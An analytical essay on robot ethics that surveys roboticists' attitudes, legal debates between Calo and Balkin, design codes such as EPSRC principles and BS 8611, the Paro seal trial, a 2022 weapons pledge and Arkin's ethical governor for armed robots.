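In *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (2023), Fleres, Veling and colleagues surveyed 57 people at four laboratories. A philosopher on the team spent about three months at a British robotics laboratory in 2017 and slightly longer at a French one in 2018, then visited two Italian laboratories for a day each in 2019. At each site he gave a seminar on the European Parliament's proposals for robot law and collected answers to a questionnaire.

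Only 33% said they had met an ethical dilemma in developing robots, while 63% said they had not. The team also asked whether social robots, which interact with people through speech, gestures and similar signals, could pose real risks to humans. Of the group of 57, 47% said yes, 39% said no and the rest gave no opinion, so the gap between yes and no was about five people. One sentence in the article says that a majority answered no, but the article's own figures contradict it.

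From the written answers, Fleres and colleagues identified four attitudes to ethics:

- Robots pose no real risk, so ethics is not relevant to robotics research.
- Ethics is useful because people will not accept robots without it.
- Ethics is essential to the field, because robots could do such things as isolate their users or invade their privacy.
- Roboticists should behave ethically because everybody should.

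People who saw no real risk often sounded like Loughlin. One participant, whom the researchers call "Yvonne", asked what danger a robot that can only talk could pose compared with an automated 36-ton truck or a program that trades millions of people's money. "Henry" expected no risks beyond those of any machinery, provided that robots support people and do not replace them. "Charles" thought governments should regulate robotics like any other industry. Someone who sees robots as ordinary machines can also want ethics to help them gain acceptance, since oven makers want their customers' trust too.

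Fleres and colleagues call Yvonne's comparison of robots with other machinery naive, which is a little unfair. A truck can kill more people than a talking robot, and the comparison is a sensible way to rank physical dangers. But it doesn't help with loneliness or privacy, which worried other participants.

Many participants distrusted policymakers because they thought politicians knew too little about robotics to regulate it well. Yvonne accused politicians of taking their ideas from science fiction. Still, Fleres and colleagues report that most participants seemed ready to accept a compulsory code of conduct, and some thought roboticists should write it themselves. This is evidence against treating the ordinary-machine view as the profession's settled opinion.

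The sample is too small and unusual to settle what the profession thinks. The team pooled the four sites because each had so few respondents. At one Italian laboratory, most of the people the philosopher dealt with were master's and doctoral students, who have had little time to run into dilemmas. All the respondents had also just attended a seminar that pointed out weaknesses in the European proposals, which may well have influenced what they wrote about policymakers. The data are not public, and the article doesn't report how many people held each attitude. The 63% could mean that dilemmas are rare in robotics, or that people with little training in ethics don't recognise them.

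### Whether a robot can be neutral

The usual reply to the neutrality thesis is that designers build values into a machine before anyone uses it. The medicine robot shows how. To check whether the resident has taken her dose it probably needs a camera, and somebody has to decide what happens to the pictures if she never touches the settings. The maker might choose any of these defaults:

| Default setting | What it makes easier | What it costs |
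|---|---|---|
| Send continuous video to the maker | Engineers can improve the robot, and relatives can check on the resident | Strangers may see her undressed or hear private conversations |
| Record for a minute after each reminder, then delete the video within a day | Staff can check a disputed dose | Footage may be gone before anyone asks for it |
| Analyse pictures inside the robot and keep only "taken" or "not taken" | The resident keeps most of her privacy | Nobody can check whether the robot was right |

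In all three cases, the resident wants to remember her medicine, and the robot could have the same hardware and give the same reminders. But the default settings balance her privacy, her safety and the company's interests quite differently. Her visitors have no choice about these settings, and if she cannot work the menu, the maker's choice is in effect permanent.

Loughlin could answer that the maker is a person too, so any fault lies with the maker, not the robot. That is right, and it preserves the claim that nobody should blame machines, but it undermines the conclusion he wanted to draw from that claim. If makers set priorities that users have to live with, the makers' decisions need ethical scrutiny, and a test based only on the intent of the person controlling the robot will miss them. Makers may also cause harm without meaning to, as when an engineer leaves continuous video switched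 on because it was handy during testing.

However, the example doesn't show that robots are special. Phones, doorbells and smart speakers also have default settings, and European data protection law already applies to them. Someone could therefore give up the neutrality thesis and still hold that robots are ordinary machines, which embody their makers' values as other machines do.

One difference, according to Fleres and colleagues, is that a robot can move its own cameras and microphones around the home. A smart speaker stays in the kitchen, but a robot that follows the resident to check that she is safe may film her in the bathroom. This is a reason for stricter defaults, though the difference is one of degree, since people also carry phones into bathrooms.

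### Whether codes reach the wrong people

Loughlin's argument about the visa form applies well to people who set out to do harm. A professional code will not deter someone who wants a robot to spy on a neighbour. But most of the trouble with the medicine robot would come from well-meaning people who had not thought about visitors, or about what a resident wants when she refuses a pill. These people are the most likely to follow a code, and it could draw their attention to something they had missed.

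The argument would also apply to the law against burglary, which burglars ignore. Nobody thinks this is a reason to repeal the law, because it lets courts punish burglars. Even the question on the visa form may be more useful than Loughlin allowed. In some countries, a false answer gives the government grounds to expel someone later, and a customer might similarly hold a robot maker to a code it had claimed to follow.

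The complaint about unenforced codes is still fair, and some advocates of robot ethics agree with it. Robohub's *Robotics needs to get political* argues that ethics "need teeth", and that roboticists should move from principles to standards and then to legislation. Loughlin's argument gives no reason to object to the legislation, although Thierer would.

### Calo's case that robots are different

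The law professor Ryan Calo gave the most detailed answer to why robots should be treated differently from ovens. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he called a technology legally "exceptional" only if keeping or rebalancing society's existing values requires systematic changes to laws or institutions, not just a few new rules. Railways arguably met this test, because their arrival helped make negligence a standard basis for liability. Calo thought robots might meet it too, because of three qualities.

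**Embodiment.** Robots run on software but can physically injure people. American courts have generally limited claims for purely financial losses from software, so people rarely sue when a word processor destroys a manuscript. When faulty software has injured someone, courts have allowed the claims to proceed. Thierer could agree with this much, since existing law can handle such cases. Calo's concern was that courts and Congress had encouraged the early digital economy by shielding companies from liability, and could not easily do the same for machines that physically injure people.

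Calo used "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody can fully predict. He preferred it to "autonomy", which suggests that robots have intentions. When an oven catches fire, an investigator can usually look for a fault, but a robot that works out its own way to clean a room might injure someone while working much as its makers intended. A civil court will then ask whether anybody could have foreseen the injury, and a criminal court will ask what the defendant intended or knew. They may find that nobody foresaw or intended the injury.

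Calo describes a legal doctrine that can help accident victims but may be hard to use when robots are involved. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, a court can presume negligence from the accident itself, because careful businesses don't let barrels fall into the street. But the victim must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. A hospital patient may be unable to show this if several robots helped to diagnose and treat her and different companies wrote their software.

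Calo used the term **social valence** to mean that people respond to robots somewhat as they do to living things. In Iraq, a soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reportedly redesigned a nursing robot called Pearl to seem more human, so that patients would take its advice about exercise and pills.

Pearl is directly relevant to the refused dose, because a more human appearance puts pressure on a resident whose right to refuse is in question, and the designers choose how much. Calo also thought that a home robot could harm privacy merely by making people feel watched. If so, even the most careful camera default would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the resident may feel watched by a robot that stores nothing.

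### Balkin's objection

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, admired Calo's account but doubted that robots have essential qualities. Balkin (2015) pointed out in *The Path of Robotics Law* that toasters have bodies too, and that a dropped laptop can break a toe. The injuries a robot causes are legally awkward because they result from programmed behaviour in changing surroundings. Such behaviour can also do serious financial or emotional damage without a body, as when trading programs destabilise a market.

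Balkin agreed with Calo that unpredictable behaviour creates new difficulties for the law, but he thought lawyers find it distinctive only because existing law has no easy answer to it. He also expected the boundary between robots and other AI systems to blur. If he is right, unpredictability is a reason for rules about software that learns, whether or not it controls a robot. A predictable floor-cleaning robot could still be treated like an ordinary vacuum cleaner, since this argument wouldn't apply to it.

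Social presence is more closely tied to robots, since a moving machine that shares someone's home is hard to ignore. But Balkin thought that here, too, interaction mattered, not physical form. Calo's examples also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. One soldier's bravery doesn't show how most people behave, and Calo acknowledged that at least one critic, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, considers the general effect overrated.

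Calo therefore makes a good case that some robots will be hard for existing law to handle, but not that all robots belong in a separate legal category. A modest version of the existing-law argument still holds. Anyone who proposes a rule just for robots should be able to name a harm that general law misses and explain why a broader rule would not deal with it. The pressure that a humanlike robot carer puts on a frail patient plausibly meets that requirement, but a worker's crushed hand doesn't, because the law on dangerous machinery already covers it.

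### When to make the rules

The argument against early rules is only partly right. The Humanoid ROBOT Act shows the danger of defining a robot by its shape, but the Foundation for American Innovation concluded that legislators need better definitions, and published a classification of robots to help them. A rule about any device that can send pictures out of a home would cover robots with legs and robots with wheels, and would leave engineers free to choose between them.

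Balkin's better reason for patience is that people keep finding new uses for a technology. In 1991 they used the internet mostly for email and exchanging files, so a law written around those uses would have missed nearly everything that mattered later. But designs can become fixed even without a law. Once a company has sold a million robots that record by default and depends on the recordings, it will resist changing the setting.

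Thierer's example of aeroplanes supports his argument less than it seems to. Trial and error worked in aviation partly because everybody notices a crash, and because governments investigated crashes and made rules in response. A resident may not notice that she has gradually stopped speaking freely in her own kitchen, and nobody will investigate why. His exception for dangers documented by thorough analysis would apply late, if at all, to harms of this kind.

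Precaution need not mean a ban, and even Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) accepts that critics sometimes exaggerate how rigid precaution is. A government could let companies sell home robots freely but require that the cameras start in their most private setting.

Loughlin's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Society already makes special rules for ordinary machines and the people who work with them when a particular danger requires them. Cooks have to follow kitchen hygiene rules, and machinists work with guards and procedures designed for particular machine tools. Treating a robot like an oven would therefore mean asking what dangers it poses and who can prevent them.

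## Binding the people who design, make and use robots

The roboticist Alan Winfield argues that the world needs ethical roboticists, not ethical robots. On this view, ethical policy should bind the engineer who chooses a camera setting, the company that sells the robot and the care home that puts it in somebody's bedroom. People who hold this view can accept that robots raise problems that ovens don't, but they deny that rules should be addressed to the robot. A person can understand a rule, see the reasons for it and be punished for breaking it. When a robot breaks a rule, it has either malfunctioned or worked as somebody designed it to, and either way a person has to put things right.

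The EURON Roadmap made the same choice in 2006, partly for practical reasons. According to Veruggio, it treated other matters as more urgent than the ethics of the machine itself, including terrorism, implants that augment the human body, and the possibility that armies would use robots against populations that have none.

The Roadmap's focus on binding people instead of machines was a decision about priorities for a ten-year period that has now ended. Anyone who still favors that focus needs a reason that applies beyond those ten years.

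### Bryson's argument that robots are tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should build, sell and treat robots as tools they own, not as companions with claims of their own. She later regretted the title because readers thought of human slavery.

Like Asaro, she starts from the fact that makers decide how a robot behaves, even if it learns, and fears that they will blame the robot for their own decisions. She adds that people may spend on a machine the time and affection that other people need. She concludes that people have a duty not to build robots to which they would owe anything. Makers could, for instance, back up a robot's memory and mass-produce its body, so that nobody has a reason to run into a burning building to save it. This would protect people like the soldier in Calo's story.

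Design and ownership alone don't show that people owe robots nothing. Breeders have shaped the temperaments of dogs for centuries, and people own dogs, but they still owe them decent treatment because dogs can suffer. Bryson's conclusion therefore depends on robots being unable to suffer, a reasonable assumption about the ones on sale now. Tony Prescott, in *Robots Are Not Just Tools* (2017), objected that nobody knows how far robotics will advance, and that future robots may combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities that only animals have had so far. Bryson can reply that nobody has to build such a robot. That reply works as long as makers know how to avoid building one and can't make more money from robots that seem to need their owners.

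### Why Asimov's laws fail as rules

Asimov's Three Laws, by contrast, bind the robot. In *Runaround*, a robot called Speedy is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury. Going near the pool is dangerous, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its drive to preserve itself because it was expensive. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong drive balance, so Speedy circles the pool, obeying the laws perfectly but never fetching the selenium, while the two men who need it run out of time.

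Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, find the same pattern across the stories. The robots usually behave logically but often fail to do the right thing, typically because of the particular context. Anyone who tried to use the laws outside fiction would soon run into similar trouble:

- A surgical robot has to cut people. If it may never injure anyone it cannot operate, and if it may injure a patient for her own good, somebody has to specify when.
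- The laws give no way to choose between two people when the robot can help only one.
- The robot must obey any human, including a burglar who tells it to unlock the door.

Loughlin and Winfield agreed in 2011 that nobody would be able to implement the laws in the foreseeable future. Robots directed by language models can now recognise many dangers from a description in ordinary words, so "harm" is less of an obstacle than it was. But recognising a danger doesn't settle whom the robot should obey or which of two people it should help.

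Murphy and Woods object above all to where Asimov's laws place responsibility. They say the laws assume "functional morality", meaning that the robot itself perceives and reasons well enough to make moral decisions. This assumption neglects what they call operational morality, the connection between a robot's actions and the decisions, assumptions and investments of the people who invent, commission, deploy and handle it. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics* (2009), Woods complained that the cultural view of robots has always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

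### Three sets of rules for people

Murphy and Woods proposed three laws of their own:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the humans and robots working together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws.

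Two of these laws still have a robot as their subject, but the duty falls on whoever designs it. For the medicine robot, responding to roles might mean that the resident can snooze a reminder, a nurse can change the schedule and a visiting grandchild can do neither. Smooth transfer of control would mean that when the robot cannot tell whether the resident has taken the dose, it passes the problem to a care worker with enough information and time to act. The phrase "appropriate to their roles" leaves the care home to decide whether the resident's refusal should outrank the nurse's instructions, and the law about deployment is only as demanding as existing professional standards.

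The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds research in Britain, took up the problem in September 2010. With the council for arts and humanities research, it invited a group that included Winfield and Bryson to a workshop, where they wrote five principles for designers, builders and users:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
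2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that they are machines.
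5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Loughlin would accept most of these rules, because they could apply equally to ovens. The main exception is the rule about deception, since people may fall in love with a robot but not with an oven. The rule about killing is weaker than it looks, because the maker of an autonomous weapon for a national army could comply with it. The rule about legal responsibility needs a system to support it, such as a register like the one for car number plates.

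The most detailed of the three sets, Riek and Howard's *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, is for people who work on human-robot interaction. Riek and Howard argue that people should have all the rights and protections in their dealings with robots that they ordinarily have with one another. They presented the code at a conference in 2014, according to Robohub's *A Code of Ethics for HRI Practitioners with Laurel Riek* (2014). Under the code, designers must respect users' emotional needs, provide an obvious way to opt out, and make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions for a court. They may make a robot humanlike only as far as its purpose requires, and should avoid racist, sexist and ableist designs. Under the same code, researchers should be sparing with experiments in which a hidden person controls the robot while the participant thinks it is acting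 alone.

Under this code, the designers of Pearl, the nursing robot in Calo's example, would have to show that the job needed a humanlike appearance. They might well argue that it did, because patients don't benefit from a robot they ignore. A code with about fifteen requirements prompts better questions than one with three, but it also gives designers more to trade off against each other.

### How a principle becomes a procedure

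The British standard BS 8611 is an attempt to give designers a method. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, in 2016 and replaced it with a revised edition in March 2023. The guidelines draw partly on the EPSRC principles, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). According to BSI (2023), the revision changed the table of hazards and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks better, and otherwise made editorial corrections. Descriptions of the basic procedure in the first edition therefore probably still largely apply.

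Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, quote the standard's definitions. An ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people encounter the hazard. An assessment then goes roughly like this:

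1. The team describes what the robot will do and identifies the groups of people or animals it is likely to affect.
2. It looks for hazards. The 2016 edition listed 20, under societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental headings. The societal ones include deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment.
3. It estimates each risk, in numbers or in words. Winfield and colleagues used high, medium and low.
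4. It decides what is acceptable. As a general principle, a robot should pose no higher an ethical risk than a human who does the same thing, and designers should make the risks as low as is reasonably practicable.
5. It reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design. If that is impracticable, it adds safeguards. It also gives users information, bearing in mind that some of them cannot read a manual or hear an alarm.
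6. It checks that the changes work, through user trials, software verification, expert advice, compliance tests, and legal, economic and social assessments.
7. It repeats the process as the design and the users change. Robots that learn need particular attention, because two identical machines may come to behave differently.

Winfield and colleagues tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear that talks, crawls and lets parents watch their child through its eyes. They thought parents would rely on the child-minding function so much that the maker should remove it, even if the company would have liked to sell it. They also wanted the bear to avoid phrases such as "I like you" and to keep a secure log that investigators could read after an accident.

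McGinn describes a disinfection robot that was about to enter the radiology department of a European hospital. The team first used an "ethics canvas", a structured way of listing a technology's effects on people, and found 49 likely effects on the main groups involved and 11 ways in which failure or misuse could affect the service. They proposed eight measures. They then used the risk assessment from BS 8611, which identified nine risks with a high likelihood and led to eight further measures. The second method evidently added something to the first, but the proposed measures aren't evidence that patients or staff were any better off.

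The method depends heavily on who takes part. Winfield and colleagues call it subjective and note that there are no agreed measures for things like a child's excessive trust in a toy. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, criticise existing standards for listing hazards without describing a process for finding them. They adapted a technique from safety engineering in which a group takes each function of a robot and asks what would happen if it came too early, came too late, never came, or did the opposite of what the user expected.

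One of the functions Menon and colleagues tested was a reminder to take medicine. Their participants, five university researchers and 13 secondary-school students in separate workshops, saw that a user might begin to trust the robot with wider medical matters, or think it was monitoring her when it wasn't. A resident who believes the robot will notice if she falls may stop carrying her alarm, yet few designers would list this mistaken belief as a privacy problem. No frail elderly people took part, although the team most wants to include them.

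The IEEE has published several related standards. IEEE 7000 gives a process for turning the values of the people affected into design requirements, and IEEE 7007 provides formal definitions for ethically driven robots. IEEE 7001 sets testable levels of transparency for groups including users, bystanders and accident investigators. IEEE 7014, published in 2024, covers machines that imitate empathy.

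### Paro, the robot seal

Paro is a robotic baby seal with white fur. The Japanese research institute AIST developed it for hospitals and care homes where live animals would be impractical. It moves, blinks and cries in response to touch and sound, as though it enjoyed the attention.

Winfield had suggested that it is unethical to create a robot that gives the impression of having feelings. Loughlin thought this rule reasonable, but used the robot seal Paro as a counterexample to show that roboticists had already broken it with the best of intentions. He also asked whether keeping pets is wrong too, since humans have partly produced their affection by taking them from their mothers. But unlike Paro, a dog that greets its owner presumably feels something.

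The EPSRC principle is more permissive than Winfield's rule, because it forbids only deception that exploits vulnerable users, not every appearance of feeling. In its commentary, the group welcomed robot pets for people who cannot keep real ones, as long as users can find out what the robot is. A resident who knows that Paro, the robot seal, is a machine and enjoys it anyway, as people enjoy puppets, is not a victim. But someone with advanced dementia may forget the explanation within minutes, and she is more likely than anyone else to believe the seal is alive and less able to check.

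IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* reported that BS 8611 advises against any robot capable of deception, which seems to rule out Paro. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more flexible. It holds that a system that pretends to care is deceptive, which makes it problematic unless the gain in welfare is large enough.

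*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest randomised trial in dementia care. The researchers recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. One group had Paro, the robotic seal, another had the same seal with the robotic features switched off, and the third had usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks. The researchers coded residents' behaviour from video and also measured agitation with a standard rating scale.

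| Video measure | Comparison | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal or activity | Paro better than switched-off seal | 13.1 (9.1 to 17.1) |
| Talking | Paro better than switched-off seal | 3.6 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Pleasure | Paro better than usual care | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) |
| Agitation | Paro better than usual care | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.8) |
| Absence of visible emotion | Paro better than usual care | 3.1 (0.7 to 5.5) |
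| Absence of visible emotion | Switched-off seal better than usual care | 3.6 (1.2 to 6.0) |

The groups did not differ on the standard agitation scale. Paro held residents' attention better than the switched-off seal did, but the trial didn't show that it improved their mood any more. This comparison matters to an assessor because the two seals differ only in the behaviour that makes Paro seem alive, and that pretence apparently increases engagement but has little other benefit.

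An assessment of Paro under BS 8611 might contain the following entries. The levels are judgements, and another team could reasonably disagree with them.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A resident believes that the seal loves her or will suffer without her | High in advanced dementia, otherwise low | Staff never claim that it is alive, and answer honestly if she asks |
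| Replacing people | The home cuts back on visits and conversation | High where staff are short | Managers record human contact before and after Paro arrives |
| Dependency | She is distressed when Paro is charging or with someone else | Medium | Short sessions, with a soft toy in reserve |
| Loss of dignity | She or her family find it childish | Medium | Staff ask first and accept a refusal |
| Hygiene | Shared fur spreads infection | Medium | Staff clean it between users |

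Some of these entries resemble what Winfield and colleagues found when they assessed Purrble, a plush creature that calms down when a child cuddles it. They worried that a child might become anxious if Purrble was unavailable, which would defeat its purpose, and they wanted it to have a washable cover.

The standard's comparison with a human is awkward here. Paid carers also act more cheerful than they feel, which most people think is part of the job, but unlike Paro, which can only keep acting charming, they can notice that a resident is frightened or in pain. The switched-off seal is a more useful comparison, because it offers something soft to hold without any simulated response.

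The assessment would probably conclude that a home may offer Paro, under conditions, to a withdrawn resident whom little else engages. For a resident who mainly needs comfort, the home should first try an ordinary soft toy, which is also far cheaper. The condition about human contact matters most, because the trial left residents alone with the seal, and an understaffed home would be tempted to do the same. The evidence covers only seven and a half hours with the seal per person, so it cannot show the effects of having one for years.

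Winfield's rule is better as a presumption against pretence than as a ban. Designers would then have to show what the pretence achieves. In Paro's case it achieves something, but less than the marketing suggests.

### Responsibility after the sale

An assessment at the design stage can go out of date when a company changes the software or a care home finds a new use for the robot. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, therefore follow responsibility through a robot's whole life. The roadmap came out of a seminar in Germany in 2023, and its more than 30 contributors were mostly researchers in robotics, computing, philosophy and social science. Like the EURON contributors, they address human responsibility, not any responsibility of the machine. They want people to be able to trace every decision and change to somebody, in five phases:

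1. During design and manufacture, designers and developers answer for safety and documentation, but also for whether anyone should build the robot at all.
2. Before deployment, an independent organisation checks it. The checks include practical tests in normal and abnormal conditions, a review of the software and a review of the risk assessment.
3. When somebody updates the hardware or software, it must be clear who may do so. An update sent over the internet can change how a car drives.
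4. During operation, people must be able to account for behaviour that emerges in real surroundings.
5. During maintenance after deployment, they must also be able to account for later changes, including changes to software that runs remotely.

Software updates are an obvious weak point for the medicine robot. Suppose a care home approves a robot that logs refused doses, and the maker then releases an update that makes it call the resident's daughter instead. The hardware and sales brochure are the same, but the assessment no longer describes what the robot does, so someone must be responsible for noticing such changes.

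The roadmap also gives an example of how researchers' incentives can work against safety. One navigation system works 99% of the time but never detects its own failures, so a vehicle unknowingly relies on a wrong position 1% of the time. Another works only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures. A vehicle that can stop when a failure is detected would then unknowingly rely on a wrong position only 0.1% of the time, a tenth as often. Araiza-Illan and colleagues think the first system is much more likely to get into a leading publication. A code that requires engineers to put safety first will have limited effect if their careers depend instead on how often their systems work.

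The contributors acknowledge that they mostly represent wealthy Western countries and that they didn't cover the law. The urgent gaps they list include "progress indicators" for responsible robotics and a way to report irresponsible practices. Without these, it is hard to tell whether any of the rules work.

### Whether codes change what people do

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known experiment, which found no significant effect from showing people a code of ethics. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each of which required an ethical decision. Some participants first saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, and an instruction to consider it. Their decisions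 did not differ significantly from those of the other participants on any of the stories.

The experiment is strong evidence that reading a code does not by itself make people behave better. It is weaker evidence about codes in working life, because the participants had no colleagues to consult and nothing to lose, and any who already knew the right answer to a short story could not improve on it. BS 8611 also works differently, because it asks a team to examine a particular robot hazard by hazard, which makes them more likely to notice problems than if they only read a code.

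Later work on related questions points in a similar direction. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate an earlier finding that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but found no such effect across 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants. For *It's About Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Many had noticed a problem without the help of a code of ethics, but insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited what they could do about it. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment with a code for roboticists.

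Codes of conduct appear to work better when organisations enforce them. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined 136 studies of unethical decisions at work. Once they took other features of the organisation into account, merely having a code had no detectable effect, but organisations that enforced one had less unethical behaviour. Most of these data are correlations, so the reason may be that well-run companies are better at both enforcement and ethics.

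Even a code that changes nobody's values can be useful. Newcomers can learn from it what experienced colleagues take for granted, and a court can use it to decide what reasonable care requires. BS 8611 is poorly suited to use in court because it is guidance, and the foreword to its 2016 edition said that nobody can claim to comply with it, so a customer cannot hold a robot maker to such a claim. The code of conduct for robotics engineers that the European Parliament proposed in 2017 was also voluntary.

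Money may matter more than any of this. Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a company that adopted all their measures could still make enough profit, and suggest a quality mark to help buyers recognise responsible products. They also mention My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned for privacy reasons. Unlike a voluntary code, a ban removes the advantage that a careless maker has over a careful one.

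### The 2022 pledge on weapons

Robot makers have made at least one promise that outsiders can partly check. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

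It did not keep weapons off the robots. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Observers identified it as a model made by the Chinese company Unitree, which has denied selling to the army. That year an American company, Throwflame, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower, apparently also built on a Unitree body.

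Neither case proves that Unitree broke the pledge, because someone can buy a robot from a dealer and attach the weapon themselves. The pledge covers what the signatories do, and they have no reliable way to control a robot once somebody else owns it. It also does not bind companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog carried a rifle at an American trade show in 2021. The pledge may have had some effect on the other signatories, but most of them had little interest in arming their robots anyway, so it is hard to credit the pledge for their good behaviour since then.

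Boston Dynamics seems to have recognised the limits of a pledge. In 2023 it supported a Massachusetts bill that would have made it illegal to manufacture, sell or operate a robot with a mounted weapon, with exceptions for the armed forces and for some police work such as bomb disposal. Unlike the pledge, the bill would have applied to customers who attach weapons to robots. The legislature didn't pass it that session.

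## Building robots that follow an ethical theory

Alan Winfield wants ethical roboticists rather than ethical robots, yet he has built one of the best-known ethical robots. The less predictable a robot's surroundings are, the harder it is for designers to decide the right action in advance, so Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, see a need for some machines to make ethical choices as they run. Such a machine needs an ethical model, which is a moral theory, or a body of human moral judgements, in a form it can apply. Engineers have turned duties into constraints and consequences into scores, but they have found virtue much harder to translate.

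### Duties as constraints

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a software component that checks a robot's proposed action against explicit constraints and blocks forbidden ones. Its name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, place it between the software that proposes an armed robot's actions and the hardware that would carry them out. If a human has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, the process goes like this:

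1. The robot's ordinary controller proposes an action, such as firing at a group of soldiers.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and orders into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot holds its fire and can try to get a better view.
4. It tests the action against every active prohibition in the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation is enough for a veto.
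5. It looks for an obligation in the rules of engagement that requires the attack. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.
6. It searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be disproportionate, the robot holds its fire.

The governor's prohibitions are deontological because no military advantage can outweigh them. Its search for the least harmful weapon is consequentialist, so the governor combines two ethical theories.

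In one test, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and its controller proposes to attack them. One constraint prohibits attacks on targets near cultural property, and the programmers have classed the cemetery as cultural property. The governor therefore blocks the attack and gives the human commander the reason. Arkin and colleagues loosely modelled the case on a real event.

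They also designed an "ethical adaptor" for when the governor permits an attack that goes wrong. It keeps a running total that they call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. In their example, a drone drops a bomb that kills two civilians and badly damages a building, neither of which its software had predicted. Each death adds 1 point, exceeding the acceptable number of civilian deaths adds 50, and the damage to the building adds 25, for a total of 77. The adaptor multiplies this by 0.75 to reflect the importance of the mission, giving 57.75. As the running total rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, and at 100 it loses them all.

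Arkin and colleagues say these numbers are arbitrary placeholders. But any real system would need numbers, and the multiplier already reflects a moral view. A more important mission gets a lower multiplier, so the same number of civilian deaths restricts the robot less.

### Whether robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers

Arkin didn't claim that a robot would behave perfectly in battle, only that it could behave better than human soldiers do. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, lists his six reasons:

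- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can take risks that a soldier would not.
- It may have better sensors.
- Its designers can leave out emotions that would cloud its judgement.
- It would not fit what it sees into a story it already expects, as people under stress do.
- It can combine information from several sources faster than a person.
- It can monitor and report the conduct of everyone on the battlefield.

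The point about self-protection is the most persuasive. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting another three seconds could kill him, whereas a robot could wait and risk being destroyed. The point about expectations is weaker, because software that has learned to recognise fighters from past images can also misread an unfamiliar scene.

Most of the other advantages depend on the robot being able to tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin and colleagues assume robots will eventually do this reliably, but concede that in most situations it was beyond the technology available when they wrote. They tested the governor only in MissionLab, a simulation program. The tests show it can apply a rule when it has the right facts, but they don't compare it with soldiers, so the claim that robots could do better remains a hypothesis.

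The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whose objections Sharkey summarises, thinks the rules are often too unclear to program. One rule of engagement in Kosovo allowed soldiers to use minimum force against someone about to endanger life unlawfully, if nothing else could prevent it. To apply that rule, a robot would have to work out what the person intended and what else might stop them. Proportionality is hard for similar reasons. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, doubts that any known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate to its military aim. Arkin's step for minimising harm needs a person to supply a number for military necessity.

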